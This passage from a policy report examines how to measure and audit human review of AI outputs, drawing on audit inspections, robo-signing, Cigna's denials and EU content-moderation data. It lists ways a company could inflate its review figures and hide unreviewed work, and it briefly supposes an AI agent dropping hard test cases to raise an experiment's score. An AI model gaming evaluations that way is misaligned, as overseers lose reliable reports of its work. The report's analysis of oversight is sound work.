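The Big Four's rate fell by more than half in a year, from about 50 of 255 audits to 20 of 256. EY's fell from 28% to 5%, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, is sceptical. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Kramer puts the odds of such a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000 and asks whether the auditors improved or the regulator became more lenient.

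Kramer's evidence is mainly circumstantial. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the rate would have been 17%, but it was 8%. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can challenge draft findings before publication, and the four firms' reports were dated across nine weeks, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier. This would be consistent with the board removing findings, but the process is confidential and Kramer calls any explanation speculative.

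The argument from the trend is weaker over a longer period. The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), so 8% is less unusual than it looks next to the 2022 and 2023 rates. International results moved the other way. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that a worldwide survey of audit regulators found slightly more listed-company audits with at least one finding in 2025 than in 2024, though regulators inspect different firms by different rules.

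The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said in October that the regulator was still working out what had produced the results. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether they reflect better auditing or more lenient inspection. A review share based on re-examination would have the same problem, because it could rise if a new firm of assessors accepted explanations that the old one had rejected, even if reviewers did nothing differently. Having both firms grade some of the same files would show how much of the rise came from the change of assessors.

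Logothetis also wants inspectors to make more use of audit firms' own assessments when choosing which clients and topics to inspect. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that this could let the PCAOB inspect more audits. The choice would then also depend partly on how candid the firms are about their own risks.

### Whether companies admit their weaknesses

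Public conclusions about controls are useful only if companies with bad controls report them. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), the accounting researchers Sarah Rice and David Weber looked at companies that later had to correct their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only about a third had reported a material weakness while the errors were occurring, which corresponds to what this report calls a reviewer's catch rate. Hindsight makes that figure look worse than it is, since some of the weaknesses may have been hard to see at the time. Even so, investors were misinformed when most of these companies reported that their controls were effective.

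Investors seem to respond to the reports. Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues found in 2009 that when auditors confirmed that a company's controls had improved or worsened, the return investors demanded for holding its shares changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. The researchers estimated that return indirectly because nobody can observe it.

The exemption for smaller companies allows a rough test of what the outside auditor adds. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They also estimated that companies lost about $719 million in earnings by leaving control problems uncorrected, and that failure to disclose problems delayed $935 million in share price falls. These two estimates are much less certain than the fee savings because the researchers had to use a statistical model to identify companies with undisclosed weaknesses.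 Managers' own assessments seem to miss, or leave out, much of what an auditor would report.

In a 2009 SEC survey, companies subject to the auditor's opinion reported spending an average of $2.87 million a year on complying with section 404 before regulators simplified the rules in 2007, and $2.33 million afterwards. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office reported that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. Much of that cost is fixed, so it is a greater burden for small companies. Re-examining 200 approvals at an hour each would cost far less than either, but would answer a narrower question.

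### The rule that would have counted partners' hours

US regulators once came close to requiring figures about the auditors who check company accounts. Investors vote on whether to keep a company's auditor, and their advocates had long complained that investors had little information to base that vote on. The PCAOB consulted on possible measures in 2015 and proposed 11 of them in April 2024. It adopted eight on 21 November 2024 in *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024).

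The first measure on the PCAOB's list, partner and manager involvement, would have required auditors to report how many hours senior people worked compared with junior staff, across the firm and on each large client's audit. TXCPA's *PCAOB Adopts New Audit Firm and Engagement-Level Metrics Disclosures* (2025) also lists average weekly hours and average annual training hours. The remaining measures covered experience, knowledge of the client's industry, staff turnover, the timing of audit work, and how often the firm's clients had corrected their accounts.

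If partners and managers worked 1,200 of the 8,000 hours on an audit, their share would have been 15%. An investor could have compared that with 8% at a similar company and asked why. The figure would not have shown whether they spent those hours questioning an estimate or sitting in meetings. A low share could also have had a good explanation, such as a simple client and experienced junior staff. As a measure, senior hours are closer to time on screen than to a review share, but they would probably have been more reliable than screen time because audit firms already record hours for billing and planning.

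The April proposal also included a measure closer to review by risk tier, the hours that senior people spent on the most significant risks. The final rule left it out. The Center for Audit Quality (2024) reported that Christina Ho, a PCAOB board member who had cautiously supported the proposal, worried that collecting such data would take audit teams away from auditing. Her objection has some force, because auditors don't need to sort their hours by risk to do an audit, and a partner who has to divide an afternoon's conversation between three risks will guess. A company that asked engineers to log how they reviewed each AI-written change would have the same problems, which is a reason to let assessors examine a small sample thoroughly without requiring logs from everyone else.

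Auditors opposed the final rule too. The Center for Audit Quality (2025) told the SEC that the PCAOB had neither properly analysed the economic effects nor followed due process. The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, warned that the burden could drive small and medium-sized firms out of auditing public companies, according to WICPA's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules on firm and engagement metrics* (2025). Both groups represent firms that would have had to publish the figures, but a fixed reporting cost does fall hardest on small firms.

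The rule needed the SEC's approval, but the PCAOB withdrew it before the SEC gave it. The SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting* (2025) records that the PCAOB filed the rule on 22 November 2024 and withdrew it on 11 February 2025, after the change of administration in Washington. The American Institute of CPAs called the decision "the right one". The PCAOB indicated that it would do more work on the rule, but it was unclear whether a revised version would appear within four years, according to Thomson Reuters' *In a win for audit firms, PCAOB withdraws transparency rules*.

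The prospects have since worsened. Erica Williams, the chair who championed the rule, had left office by the end of July 2025. The regulator's fines fell by half that year to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The new chair has made reforming inspections the first priority. Because the rule never took effect, nobody knows whether investors would have used the figures or whether auditors would have changed their staffing to improve them.

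### A conclusion or a percentage

In company accounts, the auditor's opinion concerns whether the controls are good enough to stop a serious error, whereas the review share is the proportion of outputs that received a proper check. A company could meaningfully review 95% of its AI-written changes and still have ineffective controls if the unreviewed 5% included the code that charges customers. Another could review 30% and be well protected because its unreviewed changes were trivial and automatic tests would catch a failure at once. Auditors call such tests compensating controls and can consider them when judging effectiveness, provided the tests are precise enough to catch a material error.

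Naming the exceptions also gives readers something they can act on. A statement such as "The company did not test the reports used to estimate unpaid invoices" shows which account is at risk and what has to change, which readers couldn't learn from a fall in the review share from 90% to 84%.

The conclusion leaves out almost everything less serious than a material weakness. Auditors do not have to search for lesser deficiencies, and because they may not have found them all, they should not issue a report stating that there were none. Two companies can both report effective controls when one has a handful of trivial deficiencies and the other has dozens that its auditor judged to be just short of a material weakness. If the second company's controls got worse each year, a percentage would show the decline, but the conclusion would stay "effective" until the company had a material weakness.

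The auditor's opinion on controls applies to a single date, normally the last day of the financial year, so readers may not learn about a control that failed earlier in the year. If a company replaces a broken control in September and the new one runs long enough for the auditor to test it, the auditor need not test the old one for that opinion.

An insurer that reported on AI output this way could leave out a serious lapse. Suppose it uses AI to draft 20,000 claim decisions a year, spread evenly, and claims handlers normally give 95% of them a meaningful review. For six weeks in spring, a software fault hides the medical reports from the handlers, who keep approving decisions without them. About 2,300 decisions go out with no meaningful review. The insurer would still conclude that its checks were "effective" as of 31 December, because it fixed the fault in May. If it also reported that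 84% of the year's decisions had a meaningful review, readers could tell that something went wrong, but not what or when. Under a tolerance limit like those in clinical trials, the insurer would have to report the lapse even though it ended long before December.

Deciding how much error is material is harder for AI output than for accounts. Auditors can measure a misstatement in dollars and compare it with a company's profit, but there is no comparable unit for a wrongly refused claim for cancer treatment. An insurer that borrowed the term "material weakness" would have to decide how many wrong refusals are material and publish that number so that claimants could disagree with it.

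## How could the figure be gamed, and what would expose it?

Once customers, insurers or regulators act on a review share, managers have a reason to raise it, and better reviewing is usually the slowest way to do that. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply, saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

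### Ways to raise the share without better review

Suppose a company puts 1,000 AI outputs into use in a month. People meaningfully review 400 of them, including all 100 high-risk ones, and nobody reviews the other 600, which are low-risk. The review share is 40%.

Bulk approval is the simplest way to raise the reported figure. If the review tool lets someone select 50 items and approve them with one click, the company can record approvals for all 1,000 of its items in an afternoon, and a share calculated from the approval log would be 100%.

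Loosening the definition of meaningful review takes even less effort. If last year the company counted only outputs that someone had checked, and this year it also counts outputs that someone merely read, the share goes up even though reviewers work as before.

The company can also narrow what counts as AI output. If it reclassifies 300 of the unreviewed outputs as human work, perhaps because an engineer changed a line in each, the reviewed share becomes 400 out of 700, or 57%. Splitting easy work also raises the share. If a team has its agent submit 50 of the simple, reviewed changes as ten small changes each, the company can report 850 reviewed outputs out of 1,450, or 59%, although reviewers read the same code.

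Moving reviewers to low-risk work can also greatly raise the figure. If one high-risk review takes as long as twelve low-risk ones, skipping 50 high-risk reviews frees enough time to review all 600 low-risk outputs that had gone unreviewed. The share reviewed rises from 40% to 95%, but 50 high-risk outputs go out unreviewed.

Some companies might count written comments as evidence of human review. A reviewer can then paste a change into a chatbot, ask for three questions a careful engineer would raise, and post them under their own name. The company would count this automated review as a human one, and the comments may be better than those a tired reviewer would have written.

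Rewarding reviewers for edits or rejections can do direct harm. Suppose an AI system decides 2% of benefit claims wrongly, and managers expect caseworkers to overturn 5% to show they are paying attention. At least three in five of the decisions they overturn will have been correct. In software, the result is more likely to be renamed variables and sound changes that reviewers reject once and approve an hour later.

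Much of this can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A team that has fallen behind might start approving work in batches, or a manager might pick the more flattering of two reasonable definitions.

### Robo-signing

To repossess a home through the courts, a US mortgage lender usually needs a sworn statement from someone who knows the facts of the loan. In 2010 it emerged that a few employees had been signing enormous numbers of these statements, a practice that became known as robo-signing. People and ordinary software, rather than AI, had prepared the documents, but the signatures were nominal reviews, like approving AI output without reading it.

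The best-known signer was Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC, a lender later renamed Ally Financial. According to the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), taken for a case in Maine, Stephan led a team of 14 who printed documents, filled in blanks and stamped names. His training for the job was three days beside another team leader. In the statement he signed for the Maine case, Stephan said he had the loan records under his "custody and control", but his only role in foreclosures was signing, and he could not remember signing that statement.

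Stephan testified to signing 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, and possibly 10,000, without verifying them, according to depositions collected by ProPublica. The ABA Journal calculated that 10,000 a month left 1.5 minutes for each, but that assumes 250 hours of work a month. Working 40 hours a week, Stephan would have had about one minute per document, with no time for anything else.

Other lenders did much the same. A OneWest Bank employee testified to spending "not more than 30 seconds" on each document and relying on an outside contractor to check the contents. A Wells Fargo employee checked only the dates. At Chase, Beth Ann Cottrell claimed "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". Bank of America expected staff to process up to 50 documents an hour and based their performance ratings partly on volume, according to National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior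 on FHA Loans*.

The inspector general of the US housing department later compared some signed statements with the underlying records. In 36 foreclosure cases at JPMorgan Chase, the bank had documentation of the amount owed in only four, and the amount was wrong in three of those, according to American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers*. Counting signatures would not have revealed this. Nobody could have properly checked the other 32 amounts without the paperwork, though some or all of them may have been correct.

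GMAC halted foreclosures in 23 states, and the attorneys general of all 50 states opened a joint investigation. In 2012 five banks agreed to pay about $5 billion in cash and provide about $20 billion in other relief, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mortgage deal*. The banks maintained that no wrongful evictions had occurred. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said, "We're not evicting people who deserve to stay in their house." Many of the borrowers had probably stopped paying, but the signers had no way of knowing which ones.

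### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

Cigna, a large US health insurer, uses software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software compares the code for a test or treatment with the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. If they match, Cigna pays the claim automatically. If they don't, a Cigna doctor signs the denial.

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files, and one described the job as "click and submit". The company sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

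Complaints would have exposed few mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, which had found a deficiency.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a longer reply, Cigna says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures, that it pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically, and that its denials make up less than 1% of all claims. It adds that the check happens after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care, and that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna also says its medical directors review claims whose codes don't match and have no incentive to deny them. These points are relevant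 to how much harm the denials did, but they do not explain what a doctor could review in 1.2 seconds.

Cigna says that PxDx involves no AI or algorithm, and it repeated in its formal answer to a lawsuit that PxDx is not an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025). If PxDx only matches codes, its denials are not AI outputs, and a figure for the share of AI outputs reviewed would leave out all 300,000 denials. Patients have the same interest in whether a doctor looked at their claims, even if the software is not called AI.

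Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The main ruling so far is *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. Under the patients' insurance plans, a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this condition because doctors used the software. The court held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plans' plain language. It added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

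At that stage the court had to assume that the patients' factual allegations were true, so it did not find that Cigna's doctors had failed to review anything. It dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let some patients continue with claims for breach of duty and unfair competition. Three others could not, because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their insurance claims, which they had no evidence to rebut. Patients cannot easily find out how an insurer reviewed their claims. One of the remaining plaintiffs learned about PxDx only from ProPublica's article.

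By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes 15 March 2027 as the deadline for finishing written arguments on whether the case can proceed as a class action. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

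### The implied-speed check

In both cases, dividing the time available by the number of approvals was enough to cast serious doubt on the reviews. Outsiders can check a published review share the same way if the company also publishes how much work its reviewers covered and how many hours they spent on it.

Suppose a software company says that its engineers spent 5,000 hours in a quarter reviewing two million lines of AI-written code. That is 400 lines an hour, or nine seconds a line. If it claims 20 million lines for the same hours, that is 4,000 lines an hour, or less than one second a line.

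Research on code inspection gives a rough idea of what review speeds are plausible. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk, who studied programmers on a training course, recommended in 2009 that reviewers cover no more than 200 lines an hour. In a 2006 study of reviews at Cisco, SmartBear, which sells code review software, put the limit at about 500. It reported that 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average. Reviewers may go faster through code with fewer defects, so speed may not explain all of that difference.

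The claim of 400 lines an hour is therefore twice the stricter limit but within the looser one. The claim of 4,000 is eight to twenty times too fast for reading. At 500 lines an hour, engineers could have read at most 2.5 million lines in 5,000 hours, an eighth of the 20 million. They might have tested the code instead, which can cover far more lines in an hour, but then the company should say so.

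A plausible average can hide a lot of skimming. If engineers spend 4,500 of the 5,000 hours reading 900,000 lines at 200 an hour, they have 500 hours left for the other 1.1 million lines and must get through them at 2,200 an hour, yet the overall average is still 400. Publishing the review speed for each risk tier would make skimming harder to hide, and an auditor with access to the logs could calculate the speed for each reviewer.

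Files that nobody needs to read closely, such as automatically generated code, make the review speed look worse than it is, so the company should count them separately. The company could also overstate its review hours, but 5,000 hours in a quarter is the full working time of about ten people, which an auditor can check against staff lists and calendars. Even accurate hours show only how much reviewing was possible because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a company may have the capacity for oversight and not use it.

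For other kinds of work, a company's own targets can be the benchmark. In early 2022, Cigna's internal dashboards allowed doctors four minutes to decide whether to approve a treatment in advance, according to a later report by ProPublica and the Capitol Forum. The report was reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. A former medical director recalled that colleagues objected that four minutes was too short to do the job well. Four minutes is 200 times as long as 1.2 seconds, though requests for advance approval are probably more complicated than a mismatched code for a vitamin D test.

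### Asking people to explain what they approved

A homeowner's lawyer discredited Stephan's signatures by questioning him under oath. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026 would question AI company staff for a similar purpose, but in a friendlier way. Auditors would pick a piece of research work and ask the people responsible to explain it.

The auditors would be technical experts, preferably from outside the company, who spend about two weeks learning how it works and then follow its code changes, experiments and planned releases. They could choose work because it is important or new, or because the records suggest that nobody looked at it closely. They would also choose some at random, so that the results show a trend. While they prepare, they would study the code, the results and the records of decisions without telling the team. At this stage they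 could drop any work they had not chosen at random, explaining why in a short report.

The company would then learn of the audit and choose whom to send. The auditors could summon others who had a real part in the work and disregard anyone who had none. The meeting would have to take place before people had time to learn what they had not understood.

It would last up to about 90 minutes. The auditors would ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, how it can fail and what changed along the way. Staff could use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers. Staff would need to thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, and be quite familiar with the results. They wouldn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, which is often beyond current science. Only one person in the room would need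 to be able to answer each important question.

If an agent made an experiment look better by dropping its hardest test cases, an auditor might ask which cases the team used and why the score went up. A team that had seen only the final score could not answer.

| Result | When auditors give it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone can answer adequately on everything examined, apart from minor gaps | Optional recommendations |
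| Conditional pass | There is a gap in a less critical part, or staff who left took the knowledge with them | A manager has to close the gap by a deadline, and auditors check again |
| Failure | Nobody understands something important | The company pauses every release that depends on the work, including internal use, until auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem |
| Unable to assess | The meeting does not take place in time | The same restrictions apply until it does |

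A unit that fails repeatedly would lose permission to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. Staff could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would stay in place during the appeal.

A company's claim that its engineers understood 90% of high-risk changes is hard to believe if half of its randomly chosen audits end in failure, although audit results cannot be converted into a share of work reviewed.

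### What 17 audits can detect

If a proportion *p* of all the work would fail an audit, the chance that one randomly chosen piece passes is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* pieces all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

This gives the 99% chance mentioned earlier for 17 audits when a quarter of the work would fail. The formula assumes that auditors pick at random from all the work and recognise every failure they meet. If they recognised only half of the failures, *p* would in effect fall to 12.5%, but 17 audits would still have a 90% chance of finding one.

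Seventeen audits are less reassuring when they find no failures. If 5% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 42% chance of missing all of it. Seventeen passes rule out a failure rate above about 16% with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out 10%. One failure is also weak evidence of a general breakdown, because 17 audits would find at least one 58% of the time even if only 5% of the work would fail. Bodkin and colleagues treat a failure as a reason for closer scrutiny, and a single failure doesn't support much more than that.

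### Objections to comprehension audits

The most serious difficulty is keeping auditors independent. Internal auditors may face pressure to approve a release, and outside auditors may depend on the company for income or access. With so few leading AI companies, an auditor who blocks one company's most important release could lose a large part of the market. Bodkin and colleagues prefer mandatory audits by outsiders the company cannot choose. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting independent evaluators, but neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand the work.

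People who know an audit is coming could cram for it, which is harder to prevent than the proposal suggests because an AI system can explain a large piece of code in an evening. Auditors would look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it, such as notes or recorded decisions, and would ask follow-up questions to expose rehearsed answers. Cramming has some value, since a person who has finally learned how the code works can help repair it. But it would make the audited work look better understood than the rest, so auditors should give at most a day or two of notice.

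Bodkin and colleagues estimate roughly 45 auditor hours per audit for a pilot. At that rate, 17 audits a quarter would take about 765 hours. For a company that spends billions on research, those hours are a smaller problem than delayed releases, which could cost far more and would give a company racing its competitors a strong reason to weaken the standard. Experts who can judge this work are also scarce, which makes the method hard to extend to ordinary software firms.

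Audits could also turn into a search for someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Bodkin and colleagues try to avoid this by judging the team as a whole and forbidding the use of audit results in individual performance reviews. That would help, but everyone in the room will still know who could not answer the question that stopped the release. If a company sets impossible workloads, an audit of its engineers' understanding would be a test of its own staffing decisions, so the audit report should mention the workload.

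Nobody has piloted the audits, so it is unknown whether two auditors would give the same grade or whether teams that fail produce more errors. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a pilot with no failures could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audits don't detect ignorance. A pilot could test this by including a few volunteers who had only read an AI-written summary of the work the night before. If they also passed, the audits would be of little use.

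### Which check exposes which trick

| Way to raise the share | Check most likely to expose it | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk approval | Time between approvals; implied speed for each reviewer | Reviewers who spread out their clicks |
| Loose definition | Assessors apply the published definition to a re-examination sample; the company recalculates earlier years | A token test that technically meets the definition |
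| Narrowing what counts as AI output | Totals for AI, human and unknown work; a search for AI use in a sample of "human" work | Code copied from a chat window |
| Splitting easy work | Share by line; average size of an item | Splitting that has a good technical reason |
| Reviewing only low-risk work | Separate shares and hours for each risk tier | High-risk work that someone has moved to a lower tier |
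| AI-written comments | Unaided questions about the reviewer's own comments | A reviewer who has studied the AI's comments |
| Pointless edits and rejections | Assessors judge whether a sample of them fixed anything; catch rate on planted errors | Edits that are a matter of taste |

Assessors need a complete list of outputs and should draw the sample themselves. During the foreclosure scandal, a former legal assistant at a Florida law firm testified that staff hid badly processed files from clients who came to inspect the work. The firm's lawyer denied any misconduct. An assessor of AI-written code can look for hidden work by comparing the company's list with the full history of merged changes, which is hard to alter without leaving traces. Reports and spreadsheets often have no comparable history.

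A company could report a high share of reviewed work by counting only what its tools label as AI-made, while quietly encouraging engineers to use unlabelled tools for the rest. AI use that leaves no trace is among the hardest things to detect, and software that guesses whether AI wrote a text makes too many mistakes to settle individual cases. Confidential staff interviews would probably reveal more, if people could admit to using AI without getting into trouble.

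Moving work to a lower tier can also look legitimate, because the tier depends on someone's judgment of how much harm an error could do. If the high-risk tier shrinks from 500 outputs to 200 in a year while the company's products stay much the same, assessors should re-grade a sample of the lower tier.

A shallow check may be even harder to expose. Suppose an engineer runs the same easy test on every payment change, records the result and can explain what the test does. The approvals are well spaced, the file contains real evidence, and the work meets the published definition of "checked". The engineer may even believe this is careful review. An assessor who knows payment systems might see that the test is too easy. Planted errors would show how much it misses, but only if whoever plants them thinks of the failures it does not cover.

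## What could regulators do with the figure?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to all online platforms since February 2024, probably comes closer than any other law to requiring companies to report a review share. It makes platforms report how much of their content moderation is fully automated. Content moderation means enforcing the law and a platform's own rules, for example by removing a post or suspending an account. In the second half of 2025, Facebook sent the EU records of about seven million moderation decisions a week.

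### What platforms have to report

A platform that restricts someone's content or account must tell them why in a statement of reasons. Under Article 24(5), it must also promptly send a version without personal data to the European Commission's public database. Before this, as *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains, outsiders had only totals covering six months or more and could learn little about individual decisions.

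Each database entry records whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partly or not at all automated. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which applied ten questions to one real statement from each of 25 platforms, notes that every published entry names the platform that made the decision. Entries do not show which moderator made the decision or how long they took.

Platforms also publish totals in transparency reports. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report every six months, and most others report once a year. Since July 2025 they have had to use a common template, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) lays down. It asks for:

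- the number of measures that the platform took solely by automated means, and the number it took without any automation
- the accuracy, precision and recall of the automated systems, which the largest platforms must break down by each official EU language
- the number of moderators whom the largest platforms employ or hire through contractors, and the languages they know
- the number of complaints, how long the platform took to decide them and how many decisions it reversed.

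Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system found.

These figures can set an upper limit on a review share. Suppose a platform takes a million measures in six months, 700,000 of them solely by automated means and 100,000 without automation. The other 200,000 must have involved both software and a person. If the software did most of the work on those, the platform has 900,000 AI outputs, and its review share is at most 200,000 out of 900,000, or 22%. The true share depends on what moderators did with the 200,000, but the template doesn't distinguish between a moderator who confirms the software's choice in two seconds and one who watches the whole video.

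### How reliable the data proved

*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. The platforms met the formal requirements, but most left out optional details, and a significant fraction of the data was inconsistent. Inconsistent transparency reports had also made it hard to compare platforms, as the European Commission acknowledged in *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025).

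The first reports on the common template came out in early 2026. The European Commission said in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that it was now easy to compare how much platforms moderated in areas such as scams and the protection of minors. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) tested how far the new data could be trusted by comparing eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with the 630 million statements the same platforms had sent to the database. The table shows how often each platform acted on its own initiative against breaches of its terms, and its two columns should roughly match.

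| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube (users' content) | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.2 million | 4.0 million |
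| X | none | 20.9 million |

The DSA does not require statements of reasons for deceptive bulk advertising. This may explain some of the gaps, but it is unlikely to explain why X has no entries of this kind. In other cases, the database has the higher figure. Snapchat's entries show 1.76 million actions that followed notices of illegal content, but its report shows 2,961.

The data on automation are worse. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database entries as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already described the same contradiction, so the new template did not fix it. X marked nearly all its entries as involving no automation, yet it acted on the posts the day they appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call this combination implausible.

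In its database entries, Pinterest describes 99% of its decisions as partly automated, but in its report it attributes a very high share to automation alone. The upper limit on the share reviewed by humans would therefore be about 99% or close to zero, depending on which figure one used.

Most platforms reported nearly perfect accuracy, but software can be that accurate and still miss much of the content that breaks the rules. Facebook, for example, reported an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%. If 1,000 posts in a million break the rules, software with Facebook's recall finds 520 of them and misses 480. At Facebook's precision of 96%, it also wrongly removes about 22 other posts. It still judges 99.95% of all posts correctly, which rounds to 100%. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements, perhaps because it measured the two differently.

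Only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 official EU languages. X gave them for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. X also listed more English-speaking moderators than its total number of moderators.

Staff numbers can still be useful if they are correct. Suppose a platform has 2,000 moderators who each work 35 hours a week, and people took part in 60 million of its decisions over six months. That leaves an average of at most 109 seconds for each decision, and less if moderators also looked at posts they left up.

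Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions of solely automated, partly automated and non-automated moderation, and automatic checks on the files before platforms publish them. Such a check would have caught X's impossible staff number, but it could not detect whether a platform had called a two-second confirmation a human decision. Tidy files are also weak evidence of good records. On a five-point scale, Trujillo and colleagues gave X 4.67 for its report, as high as any platform, and 1.00 for its database entries, the lowest possible score.

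### Spotting trends

To know whether a company's reviewers are keeping up with its AI, a regulator needs the company to count the same way every time, though other companies can count differently. Sampling error then limits how small a change the regulator can detect. In the earlier example, a company's 48% review share came from re-examining 200 of 8,000 approvals. If assessors do this every quarter, the difference between two quarters is uncertain by about eight points either way. A fall to 43% could easily be due to chance, but a fall to 38% probably would not be. Comparing whole years, with 800 re-examinations in each, would reveal changes of about four points.

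A change in counting can look like a change in behaviour. Pinterest sent the database about half a statement per EU user in the early data and about two per user in the second half of 2025. The second period was longer, but the daily rate more than doubled. Trujillo and colleagues find the increase odd, and nobody can tell from the data whether Pinterest moderated more or counted differently.

A rule on review shares could copy a partial remedy from the DSA template. Platforms may publish corrected reports when they find errors or change their method, but they must mark each new version and keep all versions public for at least five years. A company that changes its definition of meaningful review should also recalculate the previous year's share.

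Even a clear trend may not settle a disagreement. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 workshop about AI systems that do AI research. The participants disagreed so much about how such research works that new data might not have changed their minds. If a company's review share fell from 60% to 40%, one official might conclude that people were losing control and another that the AI needed less checking. Catch rates and incident figures for the same period would give them better evidence to argue from.

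### Choosing whom to inspect

Inspectors can work with a rough ranking, because picking the wrong company only wastes an inspection. Suppose two companies approve every AI output, but one meaningfully reviews 50% of them and the other 60%. If assessors re-examine 200 approvals at each company, there is only about a 2% chance that their estimates will rank the two in the wrong order.

Different definitions distort a ranking of companies far more, because the same company could come first or last depending on which grade of review it counts. The regulator would have to decide which grade counts for each kind of work and make sure that different companies' assessors apply it the same way, for instance by having them all grade some of the same files.

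A regulator that always inspected the company with the lowest share would also give companies a reason to hire lenient assessors. Contradictions in a company's figures are probably better leads. The Commission can see that Pinterest should explain its figures without knowing how many of its decisions were automated. Similarly, a company that says AI writes 80% of its code but counts only 40% of its new lines as AI output should explain the difference. Some inspections should be random, as some inspections of auditors are, because a company with consistent figures may just be good at producing them.

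### Setting conditions on high-risk work

Chan and colleagues expect that policymakers may have to decide whether to require minimum levels of human involvement in AI research. Such a rule might require engineers to meaningfully review at least 95% of AI-written changes to the software that monitors a company's AI agents. This use of the figure needs the most precision, because a company could lose permission for an activity over a few percentage points.

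Suppose the regulator wants to be 95% confident that the share is above 95%. The smallest test would be to re-examine 59 changes and require every review to have been meaningful. A company with a share of exactly 95% would pass less than 5% of the time. But a company at 97%, which meets the condition, would pass only 17% of the time. With 500 re-examinations the regulator could allow 16 failures, but about a third of companies at 97% would still fail. If a company makes only a few hundred such changes a year, assessors could avoid the problem by checking them all.

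The choice of 95% is also a problem. Bodkin and colleagues ask what value of a metric on AI research would show that the risk had become excessive, and note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value at which its own metrics would trigger limits. In a survey they cite, one of the 25 AI researchers warned that the more concrete a limit is, the less it relates to the danger it is supposed to prevent.

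A rule about individual outputs would be simpler to enforce. If a qualified person must check every change to the monitoring software before anyone merges it, merging a single unchecked change is a breach, and investigators can look for it in the records. The review share would then estimate how often the company follows the rule.

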